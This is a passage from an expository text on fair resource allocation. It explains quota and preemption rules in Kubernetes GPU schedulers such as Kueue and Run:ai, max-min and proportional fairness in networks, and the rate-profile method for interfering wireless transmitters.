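Many operators of GPU clusters don't apply the rule to the whole cluster. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that they commonly split the cluster into virtual clusters with fixed quotas, which are predictable but make it hard for one team to use GPUs that another leaves idle. *Kant* (2025) describes a system with separate quotas for each model of GPU.

Kueue, the standard Kubernetes system for queueing jobs, gives each team a guaranteed quota and lets it borrow unused quota from others. It divides each team's dominant usage above its quota by the team's weight. Kueue's *Preemption* explains that the system admits jobs from the team with the lowest result and, when it needs to reclaim resources, stops jobs of the team with the highest. If a team with weight 2 has borrowed 20 GPUs and a team with weight 1 has borrowed 12, the results are 10 and 12, so the first team's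 next job goes ahead. In bargaining terms, the quotas are the disagreement point and the weights set the direction of the ray.

Stopping one job to start another could go on forever, with two jobs evicting each other in turn. Kueue has two tests to prevent this, and administrators can use either or both:

- The newcomer's team must end up with a share no larger than the other team will have after losing its job.
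- The newcomer's team must end up with a smaller share than the other team has before losing its job.

If the newcomer's team would rise to 0.30 and the other team would fall from 0.35 to 0.25, the first test blocks the eviction and the second allows it. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* proves that two jobs cannot evict each other in turn under either test. An eviction is allowed under either test only if the newcomer's team, with its job running, has a smaller share than the other team had with its own job running. The reverse eviction would need the opposite inequality. The proof assumes that starting a job always raises its team's share, which can fail if the job doesn't use the team's dominant resource. It does not cover longer cycles in clusters with several levels of teams.

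Red Hat's *Configuring fair sharing* describes the same mechanism for the company's version of Kubernetes and advises administrators to use the weights to favour critical applications or high-priority teams. These weights are policy decisions and do not reflect contributions or prior claims.

Fair shares alone do not ensure that a cluster is fully used. Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, points out that Kueue and similar systems take jobs in order and admit whatever fits, with no guarantee on waiting times. Minimising the total weighted wait is NP-hard when jobs need several resources at once.

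This affects large jobs most. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* gives an example of a cluster with 100 GPUs. A language-model team has a quota of 30, a computer-vision team has 20, and they share the remaining 50 with equal weights, so each is due 25. The first team uses 10 GPUs continuously and wants to run a job that needs 60 more, so it would need 40 from the shared pool. That is more than its 25, so the scheduler keeps starting the second team's small jobs, and the large job never runs.

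Unequal weights can fail in the same way. If two queues with weights 3 and 1 share a pool, the first is due three quarters of it. But if the first queue's jobs are large and the second's are small, the small jobs fit more often, and the second queue uses far more than its quarter.

Version 2.24 of NVIDIA's Run:ai software addresses this problem by counting past usage. The scheduler compares each team's use of the shared pool over a period, one week by default, with the share its weight entitles it to. It then raises the effective weight of teams that received too little and lowers the weight of those that received too much. In the example, once the large job runs, the first team's recorded usage rises and the second team gets another turn. Taking turns is like the coin toss for the hall that two groups both needed, except that the loser is sure to go next.

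Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* describes a similar mode, in which the influence of past usage fades over time. In its sample settings, that influence halves every 168 hours, and processor use counts twice as much as memory use. The processor and memory weights set how important each resource is, whereas dominant shares depend only on supply and demand.

NVIDIA also calculates fair shares separately for each pool of machines, so a team that holds the only GPUs in one pool keeps its claim to ordinary machines in another. This avoids the problem that Mesos had.

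Jobs with equal shares of GPUs may still progress unequally, because some run much faster on newer chips and others hardly benefit. *eFAIR* (2026) names two research schedulers that address this problem. Themis compares how long a job takes in the shared cluster with how long it would take on a private share of the cluster, and Gavel measures each job's actual throughput on each type of chip. Both go back to comparing utilities instead of resources, so they need more information about each job.

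A job can also run in several ways, for example using more memory and less processor time. Zarchy, Hay and Schapira, in *Capturing Resource Tradeoffs in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation*, let users list all the ways their tasks can run. They apply leximin to the number of tasks each user completes and find that the result is Pareto-optimal but can create envy, partly because counting tasks favours users with large tasks. If one user's tasks need 1 GB and another's need 10 GB, equal numbers of tasks give the second user 10/11 of the memory. Maximising the product of the task counts avoids envy. Leximin does better when every way of running a task uses the same total amount of resources, and users then cannot gain by misreporting their needs.

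### Links and connections

Networks used max-min sharing long before clusters did. Radunović and Le Boudec trace it from early flow control methods to ATM, a networking technology where it became a popular way to share bandwidth.

In a network whose links have fixed capacities, each connection usually follows one path. A link is a bottleneck for a connection if the link is full and no other connection on it has a higher rate. Radunović and Le Boudec cite the standard result that an allocation is max-min fair if every connection has a bottleneck. For weighted max-min fairness, one compares rates divided by weights. The test is easy to apply because each link can be checked separately.

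The test needs care when a connection can use several paths. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, all links have a capacity of 1. The first sender has a direct link to the destination and a second path through a relay, and the second sender can reach the destination only through the relay. Both relay paths share one link. If the rates of all three paths rise together, the shared link fills when each reaches 1/2. The direct path then rises to 1, so the senders end with total rates of 1.5 and 0.5. But the max-min allocation for the senders is (1, 1), with the first sender using only the direct link. With weights (2, 1), the allocation is (4/3, 2/3), and the first sender also uses a third of the shared link.

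Some networks guarantee each connection a minimum rate. Water-filling then starts from these minimums and raises only the lowest rates, so a connection's guarantee counts towards its share. In GPU clusters, by contrast, spare capacity is divided on top of the quotas. Suppose two connections share a capacity of 10 and have guarantees of 4 and 1. Water-filling gives each 5. If the guarantees were quotas and the weights were equal, each connection would get half of the 5 spare units, for rates of 6.5 and 3.5.

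A single link has to send whole packets, and weighted fair queueing sets their order by giving each one a tag. In the variant called start-time fair queueing, as long as a connection always has packets waiting, each packet's tag is the previous packet's tag plus the previous packet's length divided by the connection's weight. The link sends the packet with the lowest tag first. With packets of length 1 and weights (2, 1), the first connection's tags are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and the second's are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first sends twice as many packets. The slides by Ghodsi and colleagues list several such methods, along with the Linux process scheduler, among systems based on max-min fairness.

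### Wireless transmitters

In wireless networks, equal rates can greatly reduce the total rate. Suppose a base station serves two phones in turn and can send 10 megabits per second to the nearer one and 1 to the other. To equalise their rates, it must spend 10/11 of its time on the distant phone, and each phone then gets 0.91 megabits per second. Mobile networks commonly maximise the product of the rates instead, which engineers call proportional fairness. Each phone then gets half of the time, so the nearer one receives 5 megabits per second and the distant one 0.5. Compared with equal rates, the distant phone loses 45 per cent of its rate, and the nearer one's rate rises more than fivefold.

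Wireless engineers still use the max-min rule to compute which rates are possible. Transmitters on the same frequency interfere with one another, so the set of achievable rates has a complicated shape. The rate-profile method finds each point on the boundary of this set by increasing the users' rates from zero in fixed proportions. These proportions, called the profile, are the weight vector.

Take two transmitters that each send to their own receiver with a power of up to 15. Each receiver picks up its own transmitter at full strength and the other at 14/15 of its strength, plus noise of strength 1. In suitable units, the rate of a connection is

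log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference)).

If only one transmits, its rate is log₂(16) = 4. If both transmit at full power, each signal equals its interference plus noise, so each rate is 1.

The method tests whether a pair of rates is achievable by converting each rate r into the ratio of signal to noise plus interference that it requires, 2^r − 1. This makes each requirement linear in the two powers. For equal rates of 1, each power must be at least 1 plus 14/15 of the other, and the only solution within the limit is 15 for both. Bisection on the common multiple t finds the boundary point for any profile.

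| Profile | Powers | Rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 15, 15 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 15, 9.1 | 1.37, 0.68 | 2.05 |
| (4, 1) | 15, 5.5 | 1.79, 0.45 | 2.24 |
| (1, 0) | 15, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 |

The boundary bends inwards, as it did for the two people sharing an hour of machine time, so maximizing a weighted sum of the rates with positive coefficients always turns one transmitter off. The rate-profile method finds the points in between, where both transmit. In this example those points are poor choices if the transmitters can take turns, because each would get a rate of 2 by transmitting half the time. When the interference is much weaker, the boundary bends outwards and transmitting at the same time is better than taking turns.
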